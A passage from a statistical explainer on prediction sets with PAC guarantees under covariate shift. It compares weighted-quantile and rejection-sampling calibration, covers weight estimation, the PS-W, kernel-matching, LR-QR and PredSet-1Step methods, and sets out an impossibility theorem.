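For B = 5, κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is more than a million examples, up to a constant factor. For known weights, the single-threshold argument gives usable margins with a few thousand examples. It also lets the user choose B before calibration by minimising Δ + γ. For the rare subgroup at ε = δ = 0.05, Pournaderi obtained clipping levels of about 5 with 2,000 examples and 10 with 5,000, and no clipping with 20,000.

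### Which method gives the narrowest sets?

Pournaderi compared the methods on regression tasks, where a prediction set is an interval and its size is measured by width instead of the number of labels. The table gives the median extra width over the uncorrected weighted quantile, which has no PAC guarantee. The bell-curve shift moves one input toward higher values, with weights up to 33, and both ε and δ are 0.05. The corrected weighted quantile uses an inequality by Bentkus, which gave margins about a tenth smaller than Bernstein's.

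| Method | Rare subgroup, m = 2,000 | Rare subgroup, m = 5,000 | Rare subgroup, m = 20,000 | Bell curve, m = 2,000 | Bell curve, m = 5,000 | Bell curve, m = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted quantile | 19.2% | 10.4% | 4.8% | 39.6% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Weighted quantile, clipped | 13.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 38.3% | 17.9% | 7.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 36.8% | 18.4% | 7.8% | 75.4% | 23.7% | 9.8% |
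| Rejection sampling, clipped | 11.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 7.3% |
| Weighted learn-then-test | 56.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% | 100.7% | 35.3% | 14.6% |
| Source calibration at ε/b | 99.1% | 88.3% | 81.8% | 94.7% | 82.4% | 69.4% |

Without clipping, the weighted quantile gave narrower intervals than rejection sampling in all six columns. With clipping, rejection sampling did better for small calibration sets, but the weighted quantile overtook it on the rare subgroup at 20,000 examples. Standard errors reach 7 percentage points with 2,000 examples and 2 points with larger sets, so the smallest differences could be noise.

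The order changes for mild shifts, where rejection sampling gives narrower intervals than the weighted quantile. On a smooth shift with maximum weights between 2.3 and 6, rejection sampling's intervals were 7% to 12% wider than the uncorrected ones, compared with 10% to 16% for the weighted quantile. A rough calculation by Pournaderi explains both results. Without clipping, and for small ε, the weighted quantile should do better than rejection sampling when the tail average A is less than about 0.45b at δ = 0.05, or 0.69b at δ = 0.001. The ratio A/b is 0.25 for the rare subgroup and close to 1 for the smooth shift.

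The real datasets were four tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets. The shifts were artificial, created by resampling with known weights. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the extra widths were:

| Dataset | Calibration examples | Maximum weight | Rejection sampling, clipped | Weighted quantile, clipped | Weighted learn-then-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 3,000 | 57.6 | 35% | 42% | 75% |
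| Abalone age | 2,000 | 43.9 | 51% | 75% | 133% |
| Concrete strength | 500 | 7.1 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Power plant output | 4,000 | 13.2 | 8% | 9% | 15% |

Clipped rejection sampling was the narrowest on all four datasets. This agrees with the calculation, since A/b was between 0.47 and 0.89 and the calibration sets were small. With the shifts weakened to a maximum weight of 4, the two methods were within two points of each other on the three larger datasets.

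The weighted quantile is also more conservative than it needs to be. On these datasets, its error exceeded ε for at most 0.3% of calibration sets, although δ allowed 5%. With unclipped rejection sampling, the error exceeded ε for 2.4% to 4.3% of calibration sets, which is closer to the allowed rate.

Unlike a weighted quantile, rejection sampling uses random numbers, so it can give different intervals from the same calibration set. Median widths do not show how much these intervals differ. Pournaderi ran unclipped rejection sampling 300 times on one calibration set of 5,000 examples from the rare-subgroup problem. Coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%, and the widest interval was about one and a half times as wide as the narrowest.

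These comparisons come from a recent single-author preprint, prepared with help from two AI models according to its acknowledgements. The single-threshold argument is short enough to check by hand, and the code for the experiments is public. A larger limitation for classifiers is that all the experiments used regression. A stricter level always gives larger prediction sets, but the number of labels it adds depends on the classifier's scores, so the percentages above don't apply to label counts.

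The weighted quantile also needs more information than rejection sampling, which requires only the weights and b. Its sharper margin depends on the averages K² and A, which cannot be determined from the weight of each input alone. The user can estimate upper bounds for them from unlabelled source data and reserve part of δ for the chance that the bounds are wrong. With b = 4 and 10,000 unlabelled inputs, estimating the bounds made a negligible difference. For the rare subgroup, the half of such a sample available for computing the bounds contains only two or three subgroup members on average. With 5,000 calibration examples, the weighted quantile's unclipped intervals were then 29% wider than the uncorrected ones, against 19% for rejection sampling. The weighted quantile gained a clear lead only with a million unlabelled inputs, when its intervals were 13% wider, against 18% for rejection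 sampling.

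## What happens when the importance weights must be estimated?

The guarantees for a shifted target have so far required the exact weight w(x) of every calibration input. Researchers know these weights when they create the shift by resampling, but a company that moves an image classifier to a new city must estimate them by comparing labelled images from the old city with unlabelled images from the new one.

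### Getting weights from a classifier

The usual method trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Suppose its training data contain equal numbers of both, and let η(x) be the probability that an input x came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

η(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so w(x) = η(x) / (1 − η(x))

For the car that moves from mostly day to mostly night driving, η is 0.8 for night images and 0.2 for day images, so η/(1 − η) gives the weights of 4 and 0.25. If the training data contain ten source inputs for every target input, the user has to multiply η/(1 − η) by ten.

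This approach avoids estimating p(x) and q(x), which is infeasible for photographs. But the weights become very sensitive to errors when η is close to 1. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) shows how quickly the errors in the weights grow. Suppose the true η is 0.99 and the classifier's estimate is 0.9999. The estimate is off by less than one percentage point, but it gives a weight of 9,999 instead of 99. Inputs with η close to 1 are common when the target contains many examples of something that is rare in the source.

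### Why estimated weights void the proof

Rejection sampling with estimated weights ŵ(x) yields accepted examples whose distribution is proportional to p(x) · ŵ(x). This equals the target distribution only if ŵ is correct up to a constant factor.

Suppose the car's owner estimates a weight of 3 for night images and 0.5 for day images, when the true weights are 4 and 0.25. The survivors are then 40% day and 60% night, instead of 20% and 80%. The car's predictor misses 5% of day images and 30% of night images, so its error is 20% among these survivors, but 25% under the true weights. At ε = 0.21, the binomial rule would wrongly accept this predictor if the calibration set were large enough. More labelled data makes this mistake more likely, because the error measured on the survivors tends to get closer to 20%.

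Overestimating even one weight by a large amount can also cause problems, because it raises b so much that almost no calibration examples remain and the predictor returns every label.

Pournaderi cites a bound by Lei and Candès on how much coverage wrong weights can lose under the marginal guarantee. It limits the loss to half the source average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)|. Pournaderi also proves a counterpart for the PAC guarantee. In the car example, half the average is 20 percentage points, but the predictor's error is only 5 points higher than it appears. The larger difficulty is that computing the bound requires knowing w.

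### The PS-W algorithm

In the paper that applied rejection sampling to calibration sets, Park and colleagues also gave an algorithm for unknown weights, called PS-W. It replaces each estimated weight with an interval, then chooses a threshold that is safe for every combination of weights inside the intervals. Besides the m labelled calibration examples, it needs n unlabelled calibration inputs from the target. The steps are:

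1. Train the source-or-target classifier on separate data, and use it to compute a rough weight for every calibration input.
2. Divide the range of rough weights into K bins that hold equal numbers of inputs.
3. For each bin j, count the source and target calibration inputs that fall into it. Compute lower and upper Clopper-Pearson bounds on the bin's true source share p_j and its true target share q_j.
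4. Give every input in the bin the same interval of possible weights, from (lower bound on q_j − E) / (upper bound on p_j + E) to (upper bound on q_j + E) / (lower bound on p_j − E). Replace any negative difference with zero.
5. Set b to the highest upper weight in any bin.
6. Draw the random numbers V_i. For each candidate τ, keep a calibration example that C_τ misses if V_i is at most its upper weight divided by b, and keep a hit if V_i is at most its lower weight divided by b. Choose the highest τ for which the Clopper-Pearson bound on the survivors' error is at most ε.

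The rough weights only decide which inputs share a bin. If the classifier is overconfident, the counts in step 3 correct the weights, as long as inputs in the same bin have similar true weights.

The allowance E covers the remaining differences within a bin. Multiply the density p(x) by the volume of the bin that contains x. If the density is constant across the bin, the result is exactly p_j. The algorithm assumes that it differs from p_j by at most E, and likewise for q, so E = 0 would mean that both densities are constant in every bin. (The formal condition in the paper is slightly stronger.)

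### Why misses get the upper weight

Rejection sampling is more likely to keep an example with a higher weight. Suppose it keeps 1,000 examples, of which 84 are misses (8.40%). Raising the weight of a missed example can only add a miss, which would raise the miss rate to 85/1,001, or 8.49%. Lowering the weight of a hit can only remove a hit, which would raise the miss rate to 84/999, or 8.41%. The Clopper-Pearson bound rises in both cases.

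This is true for each example regardless of the others, so using the upper weight for every miss and the lower weight for every hit gives the highest bound the intervals allow. An algorithm can therefore find the worst case without searching through all the combinations of weights.

If the intervals contain the true weights, the worst-case bound is at least as high as the bound the true weights would give, so PS-W picks a threshold no higher than rejection sampling with the true weights would have picked. That threshold fails with probability at most δ_C, and the intervals fail with probability at most δ_w, so the guarantee fails with probability at most δ_C + δ_w. Because these probabilities add, PS-W can use the same calibration inputs to estimate the weights and choose the threshold.

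Park and colleagues set δ_C = δ_w = δ/2. Halving δ has little effect on the last step: with 1,000 survivors, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, it lowers the number of permitted misses from 61 to 60. The other half, δ_w, has to cover the bounds on the source share and target share of each of the K bins, so they give each bound a failure probability of δ_w/(2K).

Dividing δ_w by 2K is a small error because each of the 2K shares has both a lower and an upper bound. As printed, the failure probabilities of these 4K bounds add up to 2δ_w. Using δ_w/(4K) instead repairs the proof and widens the intervals by only about 3%.

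A second gap is that the theorem for rejection sampling assumes b is fixed in advance, whereas step 5 computes it from the calibration inputs. The paper states that the guarantee still holds but gives no separate proof. A cautious user can estimate the intervals and b from other unlabelled source inputs, which are usually easy to obtain.

### One bin in numbers

For example, with m = 50,000 source examples, n = 10,000 target inputs, K = 10 and δ = 0.00001, each Clopper-Pearson bound has a failure probability of 0.00000025. If one bin contains 5,000 source inputs (10%) and 2,000 target inputs (20%), the point estimate of its weight is 20%/10% = 2.

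The bounds put the source share between 9.34% and 10.69%, and the target share between 18.04% and 22.07%. With E = 0.001, the value used in the experiments, the interval for the weight is

(0.1804 − 0.001) / (0.1069 + 0.001) ≈ 1.66 to (0.2207 + 0.001) / (0.0934 − 0.001) ≈ 2.40

With E = 0, the interval would be 1.69 to 2.36, so most of its width comes from sampling error, mainly from the smaller target sample.

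Suppose b = 5, and a threshold misses 500 of the 5,000 source examples in the bin. With the weight of 2, rejection sampling would keep 40% of the examples, or 200 misses and 1,800 hits, for an error of 10%. In the worst case, PS-W keeps 48% of the misses and 33% of the hits, or about 240 and 1,500, so the error appears to be 13.8%.

If every bin had an interval this wide, an actual error of about 7.1% would look like 10%. Uncertainty about the weights therefore leads to a predictor that errs less often than requested and returns larger sets.

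Some of this caution looks unnecessary. If all inputs in a bin have the same weight, its misses can't have a weight of 2.40 while its hits have 1.66, so a worst case with one weight per bin would be less pessimistic. Park and colleagues mention that the worst case could also use the fact that the weights average 1 over the source, but it would then be hard to compute. Pournaderi gives an exact guarantee for the weighted quantile with interval-valued weights, so intervals don't require rejection sampling.

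### The DomainNet and ImageNet experiments

Park and colleagues tested PS-W on two kinds of shift. DomainNet contains images of 345 kinds of objects in six styles: sketches, clip art, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and infographics. The source was a mixture of all six styles, and the target was either one style or, as a control, the same mixture. Two harder shifts used ImageNet photographs as the source. The target was either ImageNet-C13, which contains copies of the photographs altered by 13 synthetic corruptions, or a set of adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to make a network fail.

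The calibration sets had 50,000 examples for DomainNet and 20,000 for ImageNet, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. The scores came from a ResNet101 network trained with unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled target images to make the network's internal features look alike for source and target. This table gives the average error and set size over 100 random trials for three of the nine shifts:

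| Method | Sketch (345 labels) | Infograph (345 labels) | ImageNet-C13 (1,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial rule, no correction | 14.2%, 13.1 labels | 36.3%, 36.4 labels | 12.7%, 9.3 labels |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 11.6%, 18.6 labels | 11.4%, 165.1 labels | 11.1%, 67.0 labels |
| Source calibration at ε/b | 2.0%, 141.7 labels | 0%, 345 labels | 0%, 1,000 labels |
| Rejection sampling, classifier weights | 9.7%, 28.2 labels | 8.5%, 202.6 labels | 0%, 1,000 labels |
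| Rejection sampling, binned weights without intervals | 10.5%, 26.1 labels | 10.7%, 177.4 labels | 9.5%, 15.9 labels |
| PS-W | 7.8%, 40.3 labels | 7.8%, 216.4 labels | 6.1%, 35.8 labels |

The uncorrected rule exceeded the 10% error limit on five of the nine shifts. Weighted conformal prediction came closer to the limit but exceeded it on the same five. PS-W's error stayed below 8% on all nine.

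The intervals account for much of the increase in size. On sketches, binned weights without intervals gave sets of 26 labels and an error slightly over the limit, while PS-W needed 40. For one painting, the uncorrected set contained only "asparagus", and PS-W added basket, bread, carrot, harp, lobster and toothbrush. Even with no shift, PS-W returned 17.0 labels on average, and the uncorrected rule returned 10.5.

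On infographics, PS-W's sets contained 63% of all labels. The network's top guess was wrong for 71% of these images, compared with 37% of the sketches, so no threshold could have produced small sets at 10% error. The correction stops a poor classifier from appearing reliable, but the resulting sets are of little use for identifying what is in an image.

### How strong is the evidence for PS-W?

Park and colleagues claim that PS-W has the smallest average normalised size among the methods that always meet the error limit. Normalised size is the share of all labels that a set contains. The individual results support this claim, with averages over the nine shifts of 0.56 for calibration at ε/b, 0.32 for rejection sampling with classifier weights and 0.12 for PS-W.

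But the advantage over rejection sampling comes entirely from the two ImageNet shifts, where rejection sampling returned every label. On the seven DomainNet rows, rejection sampling's average is 0.13, slightly smaller than PS-W's 0.15, and its average error was below 10% on each. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it did slightly better there and attribute its failure on ImageNet to uncalibrated weights, which is plausible. At δ = 0.00001, the binomial rule needs at least 110 accepted examples, so with 20,000 examples it fails once b exceeds about 180. A single image that the classifier gives a 99.5% probability of being from the target already has a weight near 200.

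PS-W is the safer choice of the two, since rejection sampling with classifier weights has no guarantee and nothing warns the user when its weights are too low. The experiments can't confirm PS-W's guarantee at the stated confidence, though. Even if a method stays within the error limit in 100 independent trials, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than 3% of the time, which is about 3,000 times the chosen δ of 1 in 100,000. Confirming a failure rate that low would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials do show that PS-W's margin was large enough to cover whatever errors its weights had on these data.

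The proof depends on E, which the experimenters set by hand. Suppose the bin from the worked example mixes equal numbers of source images with true weights of 1 and 3, so their average weight is still 2. If the predictor misses 5% of the images with weight 1 and 25% of those with weight 3, its error on target images from this bin is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25%, or 20%. Weighting all the images equally gives an estimate of only 15%. The interval from 1.66 to 2.40 contains neither true weight, and more data would make it narrower. For the interval to include both, E would have to be about 0.037, or 37 times the value in the experiments, and the interval would then run from 1 to about 4.5.

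Nobody can measure the right E for a network with 2,048 features, because it depends on the two densities at every point. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and note that guaranteeing a small E would generally require a number of bins exponential in the number of features. They used 10 bins. PS-W still met the error limit with E = 0 in their tests, which suggests that grouping inputs by rough weight works well in practice, though it may also reflect how conservative the worst-case weights are. For a new dataset, the guarantee is that the error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if inputs in the same bin have nearly the same weight.

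When the target is one of six styles in the source mixture, every target image could have come from the source. In the ImageNet experiments, however, the target images are corrupted or adversarial, and such images have almost no chance of appearing among the ordinary photographs in the source. Their importance weights in terms of pixels are practically infinite, so no method that relies on these weights applies.

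The experiments therefore compute weights for the network's features, which domain adaptation has made similar for the two kinds of image. This may restore overlap, but the covariate shift assumption must then hold for the features as well. For example, if 95% of the clean photographs with a given feature vector show turtles, 95% of the corrupted photographs with that vector must also show turtles. Domain adaptation can't ensure this because it has no target labels, and it can match the overall feature distributions while mixing up the classes.

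On the adversarial images, most of the benefit came from the adapted network. It mislabelled 28.05% of them, while a ResNet101 trained only on the source mislabelled 99.97%. With the adapted network, even the uncorrected binomial rule had an error of only 9.0%, compared with 4.9% for PS-W. The theorem doesn't explain these good results.

### Matching averages instead of densities

Laghuvarapu and colleagues avoid dividing by 1 − η. They use kernel mean matching, a 2006 method that chooses all the calibration weights at once so that the weighted calibration inputs resemble the target inputs. Similarity is measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. Each weight is capped, at 30 in their experiments, and the weights must average about 1. The method then takes a weighted quantile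 of the calibration scores.

When the target contains inputs unlike anything in the source, no weights can make the averages match. Laghuvarapu and colleagues introduce a selective version that also gives each target input a number between 0 and 1 and optimises these numbers together with the weights. It discards target inputs with low numbers, recomputes the weights for the rest, and makes predictions only for the inputs it keeps. The user sets the minimum average of these numbers, which was 0.5 in the experiments.

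They tested both versions on five drug-discovery tasks with two labels each, such as whether a molecule is toxic. The target was the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of the dataset. At a nominal coverage of 90%, the average coverage over five runs was:

| Task | No correction | Classifier weights | Kernel matching | Selective matching | Molecules kept by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
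| AMES (mutations) | 69.8% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 71% |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 58.6% | 93.1% | 84.7% | 89.2% | 58% |
| BBB-Martins (entry to the brain) | 43.9% | 46.7% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 60% |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 77% |
| HIV (blocking the virus) | 68.4% | 99.7% | 78.7% | 88.0% | 62% |

Across nominal levels from 50% to 95%, selective matching had the smallest average gap between nominal and actual coverage on all five tasks. Classifier weights were erratic. On the HIV task, they gave 99.7% coverage at every nominal level, so nearly every set must have contained both labels. A few very large weights probably dominated the quantile.

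The comparison favors the selective method, because it makes predictions only for the 58% to 77% of molecules that most resemble the calibration data, while the other methods make predictions for all of them. Abstaining is sensible when a laboratory can test the remaining molecules. But the paper doesn't report set sizes, which matter especially with two labels, since a set that contains both is uninformative. Even with selection, coverage on BBB-Martins was more than 20 points below the target.

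There is a theoretical bound, which has the two layers of a PAC statement. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration labels, coverage differs from 1 − ε by at most

c · MMD + 2a + (5 + √( ln(1/δ)/2 )) / √m̂

where m̂ is the effective sample size. The constants c and a describe how smoothly the score distribution varies with the input, and the MMD is the distance to the true target distribution. Nobody knows these three quantities. Even if the first two terms were zero, the last would exceed 5 percentage points at δ = 0.05 unless m̂ were above about 15,500. The calibration sets had between 305 and 6,169 molecules. The bound explains why a good match and a large effective sample size both matter, but no user can turn it into a threshold with a certified error. The paper's formal conclusion is that coverage approaches the intended level as the data grow.

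### Adjusting the threshold without estimating the weights

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, let the threshold vary with the input. Their method, LR-QR, uses s(x, y) = −f(x, y), which is low for plausible labels, and includes every label with s(x, y) ≤ h(x). It then chooses the function h and a number β to minimise

E_P [ loss(h(x), s(x, y)) ] + λ ( β² E_P [ h(x)² ] − 2β E_Q [ h(x) ] )

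The loss is the quantile regression loss. It equals 1 − ε times the amount by which h(x) is too low to include the true label, or ε times the amount by which h(x) is higher than necessary. Computing the other two terms requires only unlabelled inputs from the source and the target.

These terms depend on the weights even though w(x) does not appear in them, because the weighting identity gives E_Q[h(x)] = E_P[w(x) · h(x)]. The expression in brackets therefore equals E_P[(βh(x) − w(x))²] minus a constant, and minimising it pulls the threshold function towards a multiple of the true weights. The user has to estimate two averages accurately, which is much easier than estimating a function of thousands of variables.

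Setting the derivatives to zero shows why this leads to the right coverage. With unlimited data and continuous scores, and if the family of functions that h comes from is linear and includes w, the coverage on the target is

1 − ε + 2λβ · E_P [ (βh(x) − w(x))² ]

Since β is positive, this is at least 1 − ε. If the family doesn't include w, coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on how far w is from the family.

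Joshi and colleagues tested LR-QR on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells that had received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. The images come from 51 laboratory experiments, which differ in lighting and in the appearance of the cells. A network had learned from 37 of the experiments. Each of the other 14 served in turn as the target, with the remaining 13 as the source. These are the average distances from the nominal coverage of 90%, in either direction:

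| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction, no correction | 5.36 points |
| Distributionally robust method | 5.25 points |
| Weighted conformal prediction, classifier weights | 4.03 points |
| Doubly robust method | 2.62 points |
| LR-QR | 1.56 points |

LR-QR's set sizes were similar to those of the other methods, so it did not gain its accuracy by returning more labels. This test is more natural than resampling with known weights because the differences between the laboratory experiments are real.

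The measure counts 88.4% and 91.6% coverage as equally good, which is a drawback for someone who wants a PAC guarantee, because 88.4% violates a 10% error limit. LR-QR aims at average coverage on the target. It has a theorem that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, but only for "sufficiently large" samples, and the shortfall it permits depends on unspecified constants and the unknown distance between w and the chosen family.

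A user also can't fix this by running the binomial rule at a stricter level. LR-QR fits a whole function to the labelled data, so the argument that reduced the choice of threshold to one event at τ* no longer applies. A possible remedy is to fit h on one part of the labelled data, treat f(x, y) + h(x) as a new score, and use PS-W on the rest to calibrate a single threshold for it. The fitted function might make the sets smaller, but their guarantee would again depend on the bins and on E.

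## Is a finite-sample guarantee possible when the covariate shift is completely unknown?

The PS-W guarantee depends on a bound E that nobody can measure for a deep network. Qiu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do without this bound if the inputs are continuous and the guarantee has to hold for every covariate shift. This is true even when the user has labelled source data, unlabelled target inputs and good reason to assume covariate shift.

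### The impossibility result

Suppose a method satisfies the PAC guarantee on the target for every covariate shift in which all target inputs are also possible under the source. Then for each such shift and almost every label y,

Pr [ y ∉ C_S(x) ] ≤ ε + δ, for an input x from Q

The probability is taken over the calibration data, the new input and any random numbers the method uses. The label y is fixed and may be completely wrong for the input. With ε = δ = 0.05, a method that predicts adults' heights from photographs would have to include almost any given height around nine metres in at least 90% of its sets.

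The formal result is for continuous labels such as height, but Qiu and colleagues state that a similar one holds for discrete labels. A PAC guarantee limits the average error to (1 − δ)ε + δ, which is 9.75% here. Under the discrete result, a classifier with 1,000 labels would then include each label at least 90.25% of the time, so its sets would contain at least 902.5 labels on average.

A rule that ignores the data achieves exactly this size. With probability 5%, it returns the empty set for every input. Otherwise, it returns all 1,000 labels for a random 95% of inputs and none for the rest. So no method with this universal guarantee can produce smaller sets on average than this rule does. The sample size doesn't appear in the bound, so collecting more data doesn't lower it.

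### The proof

Covariate shift means that label and population (source or target) are conditionally independent given the input, so once we know the input, learning which population an example came from gives no further information about its label. The proof relies on a theorem from *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018). If the variable we condition on is continuous, any test that wrongly rejects conditional independence with probability at most α, whatever the distribution, also rejects with probability at most α when conditional independence is false, which is no better than rejecting at random.

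Qiu and colleagues turn a prediction method into such a test:

1. A PAC method misses the label of a new target example with probability at most α = ε + δ, averaged over calibration sets.
2. Draw one more labelled example, which may come from either population. If it comes from the target, reject covariate shift when the prediction set misses its label. If it comes from the source, reject with probability α, using a random number. Under any covariate shift, this test rejects with probability at most α.
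3. By the theorem, it also rejects with probability at most α when covariate shift does not hold.
4. Now replace all target labels with values very close to some chosen y. The method never sees target labels, so it builds the same sets as before. By step 3, those sets still miss the new labels with probability at most α, so they must contain values near y at least 1 − α of the time.

For example, suppose that among source photographs with a certain appearance, 99% show huskies and 1% show wolves, while in the target population all such photographs show wolves. This can be a covariate shift, even though the label probabilities seem to have changed, if the last decimal places of the pixel values follow one pattern for huskies and another for wolves. The complete input then determines the label in both populations, and only the frequency of the wolf pattern differs. A finite sample can't rule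 this out, because the pattern can be arbitrarily complicated and no continuous input occurs twice. A method that is valid for every covariate shift must therefore include "wolf" in its prediction sets for these photographs.

### Assumptions that restore the guarantee

If these photographs are equally common in both populations, the wolf pattern has an importance weight of 100, because its share of them grows from 1% on the source to 100% on the target. A user who knows that no weight exceeds 10 can rule this shift out, because the pattern could then make up at most 10% of these photographs on the target. More generally, if the maximum weight is b, the error rate on the target is at most b times the error rate on the source. Calibrating on the source at ε/b therefore gives a finite-sample guarantee even if the user knows nothing else about the weights.

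Knowing only that the importance weights have some finite maximum is not enough for a guarantee. For any covariate shift, mixing a tiny share of the target distribution into the source makes the weights bounded, and if the share is small enough, the data will almost certainly look the same. A method that worked for every bounded shift would therefore also work for unbounded ones, which the theorem rules out.

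Other methods with finite-sample guarantees also restrict the possible shifts:

- Rejection sampling uses exact weights. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence becomes testable when the distribution of one variable given the conditioning variable is known. Here, that means knowing how likely each input is to come from the target.
- For interval-valued weights, Pournaderi obtained an exact guarantee in 2026 that covers only shifts whose weights lie inside the intervals.
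- PS-W's allowance E excludes hidden patterns by requiring inputs in the same bin to have nearly the same weight.

Wang and Goel's 2026 theorem for learned clipped weights must also depend on some restriction, because no learner could find an arbitrary pattern in the last decimal places.

Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, prove a similar impossibility result for the marginal guarantee. They conclude that useful finite-sample sets require complete prior knowledge of either the shift or the label probabilities given the input. Taken literally, this is too strong, because partial knowledge, in the form of a known maximum weight, is enough for a valid method.

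### When inputs take finitely many values

Shah and Peters note that their theorem needs a continuous conditioning variable. If the variable has only two values, one can test for independence separately at each value, and prediction sets can use the same idea.

If each input in the earlier example consists only of the word "easy" or "hard", covariate shift can change how common each kind is, but not the error within each kind at a given threshold. We can therefore run the binomial rule once for each kind, with ε = 0.15 and failure probability δ/2. With 5,000 source examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, the rule allows about 700 misses per kind. Returning one label for easy inputs causes about 500 misses, which is acceptable. Returning two labels for hard inputs causes about 1,000, which is too many, so the rule returns all three.

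With probability at least 1 − δ, both error rates are at most 15%, and so is the error of any mixture of the two. The inputs have no decimal places, so errors cannot depend on a pattern in the last digits. The guarantee therefore covers every possible target without using any target inputs.

The number of labelled examples needed grows with the number of possible inputs. Six variables with five categories each have 15,625 combinations. With ε = δ = 0.05, each combination would need at least 247 labelled examples before its prediction sets could exclude any label, or about 3.9 million in total. PS-W could instead give each combination its own bin, with E equal to zero, and control only the average error, but it would still have to estimate 15,625 weights. Digital photographs also have finitely many possible values, but so many that two photographs are almost never identical, so the finite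 case doesn't help with them in practice.

### A guarantee that becomes exact as the data grow

Qiu and colleagues respond by relaxing the confidence level. A method is asymptotically PAC if

Pr [ error_Q(C_n) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ − r_n, where r_n approaches zero as n grows

and n counts the source and target examples together. The remainder r_n depends on the shift, so no sample size makes it small for all shifts at once. Shah and Peters show that even in the limit, a test whose level holds uniformly over all distributions has no power. The theorems about asymptotic methods therefore assume that certain functions can be learned fast enough.

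The main method of Qiu and colleagues is PredSet-1Step. Let e_τ(x) be the probability that C_τ misses the true label of input x. The target error can be written in two ways:

error_Q(C_τ) = E_Q [ e_τ(x) ] = E_P [ w(x) · miss ]

where "miss" is 1 if C_τ misses the label and 0 otherwise. The first version requires an estimate of e_τ, and the second requires an estimate of w. PredSet-1Step uses both:

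1. Divide the data at random into folds. The experiments used two.
2. For each fold, use the data outside it to train a source-or-target classifier, which gives estimated weights ŵ(x).
3. On the same outside data, train a model for each candidate threshold that predicts whether C_τ will miss a source example's label. This gives ê_τ(x).
4. Within the fold, average ê_τ(x) over the target inputs. Then add the source average of ŵ(x) · (miss − ê_τ(x)), which is called the one-step correction. Average the results over the folds.
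5. Add a margin of z · σ̂/√n to get an upper confidence bound on the error. Here σ̂/√n is the estimated standard error, and z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05.
6. Choose the highest τ for which this bound, and the bound at every lower candidate, is below ε. If none qualifies, set τ = 0.

Using separate folds, or cross-fitting, matters because a flexible model can memorise its training examples. If step 4 reused those examples, miss − ê_τ(x) would be close to zero and the correction would have almost no effect. Step 6 needs no union bound, for the same reason that weighted learn-then-test needs none.

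### Why two wrong estimates can give a nearly right answer

Return to the two-group example, where the target error at a threshold of 0.3 is 18%. The true weights are 0.4 for easy inputs and 1.6 for hard ones, and the true miss rates are 10% and 20%. Suppose we estimate the weights as 0.7 and 1.3, and the miss rates as 10% and 14%. With unlimited data, the three possible estimates of the target error would be:

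- From the miss rates alone: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.14, or 13.2%.
- From the weights alone: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1.3 × 0.20, or 16.5%.
- From the one-step estimate: 13.2% plus 0.5 × 1.3 × (0.20 − 0.14), or 17.1%.

The one-step estimate is closest because its bias is a product of the two errors. By the weighting identity, the target average of ê_τ equals E_P[w · ê_τ], so

bias = E_P [ w · ê_τ + ŵ · (e_τ − ê_τ) ] − E_P [ w · e_τ ] = E_P [ (ŵ − w) · (e_τ − ê_τ) ]

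In the example, this is 0.5 × (−0.3) × 0.06, or −0.9 percentage points. If either function were exactly right, the bias would be zero.

The bias has to be small compared with the margin in step 5, which shrinks as 1/√n. Let r_w and r_e be the typical errors of the estimated weights and miss rates. Qiu and colleagues show that the shortfall in confidence is at most a constant times

√( √n · r_w · r_e ) = n^(1/4) · √( r_w · r_e )

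plus a usually negligible term for the chance that an estimated weight is extremely large. The shortfall disappears if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). One can shrink more slowly if the other makes up for it. The result also requires the true weights to be bounded, though the user doesn't need a sharp bound.

This bound can decrease very slowly. In an example with a single numerical input, Qiu and colleagues show that a simple estimator of e_τ has an error of order n^(−1/3). If the weights are equally hard to estimate, the bound on the shortfall is of order n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. Qiu and colleagues expect that the bound can be improved, so the true shortfall may be much smaller. But the constant in the bound is unknown, so a user can't calculate how much confidence a particular data set provides.

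### Where double robustness holds

An estimator is doubly robust if it converges to the right value when at least one of two estimated functions is right. The one-step estimate of the error has this property, but PredSet-1Step as a whole generally does not.

Suppose the model for e_τ is wrong and never improves, while the error in the weights shrinks as n^(−1/3). The bias can then shrink as n^(−1/3), so the estimate still converges to the true error. But the margin shrinks faster, as n^(−1/2), and eventually becomes much smaller than the bias. If the bias is negative, the upper bound falls below the true error on most data sets, so the stated confidence is wrong.

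Qiu and colleagues identify two cases in which the asymptotic PAC guarantee is doubly robust. In the first, one function is known exactly and the method uses it directly. For example, a study might measure everyone's inputs and then use known probabilities to select whose outcomes to measure. If the known function is w, the method also needs the expected share of source examples in the combined data. In the second case, both functions are estimated with parametric models such as logistic regression, and at least one model is correct. The user must then change the method slightly and calculate the margin with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data.

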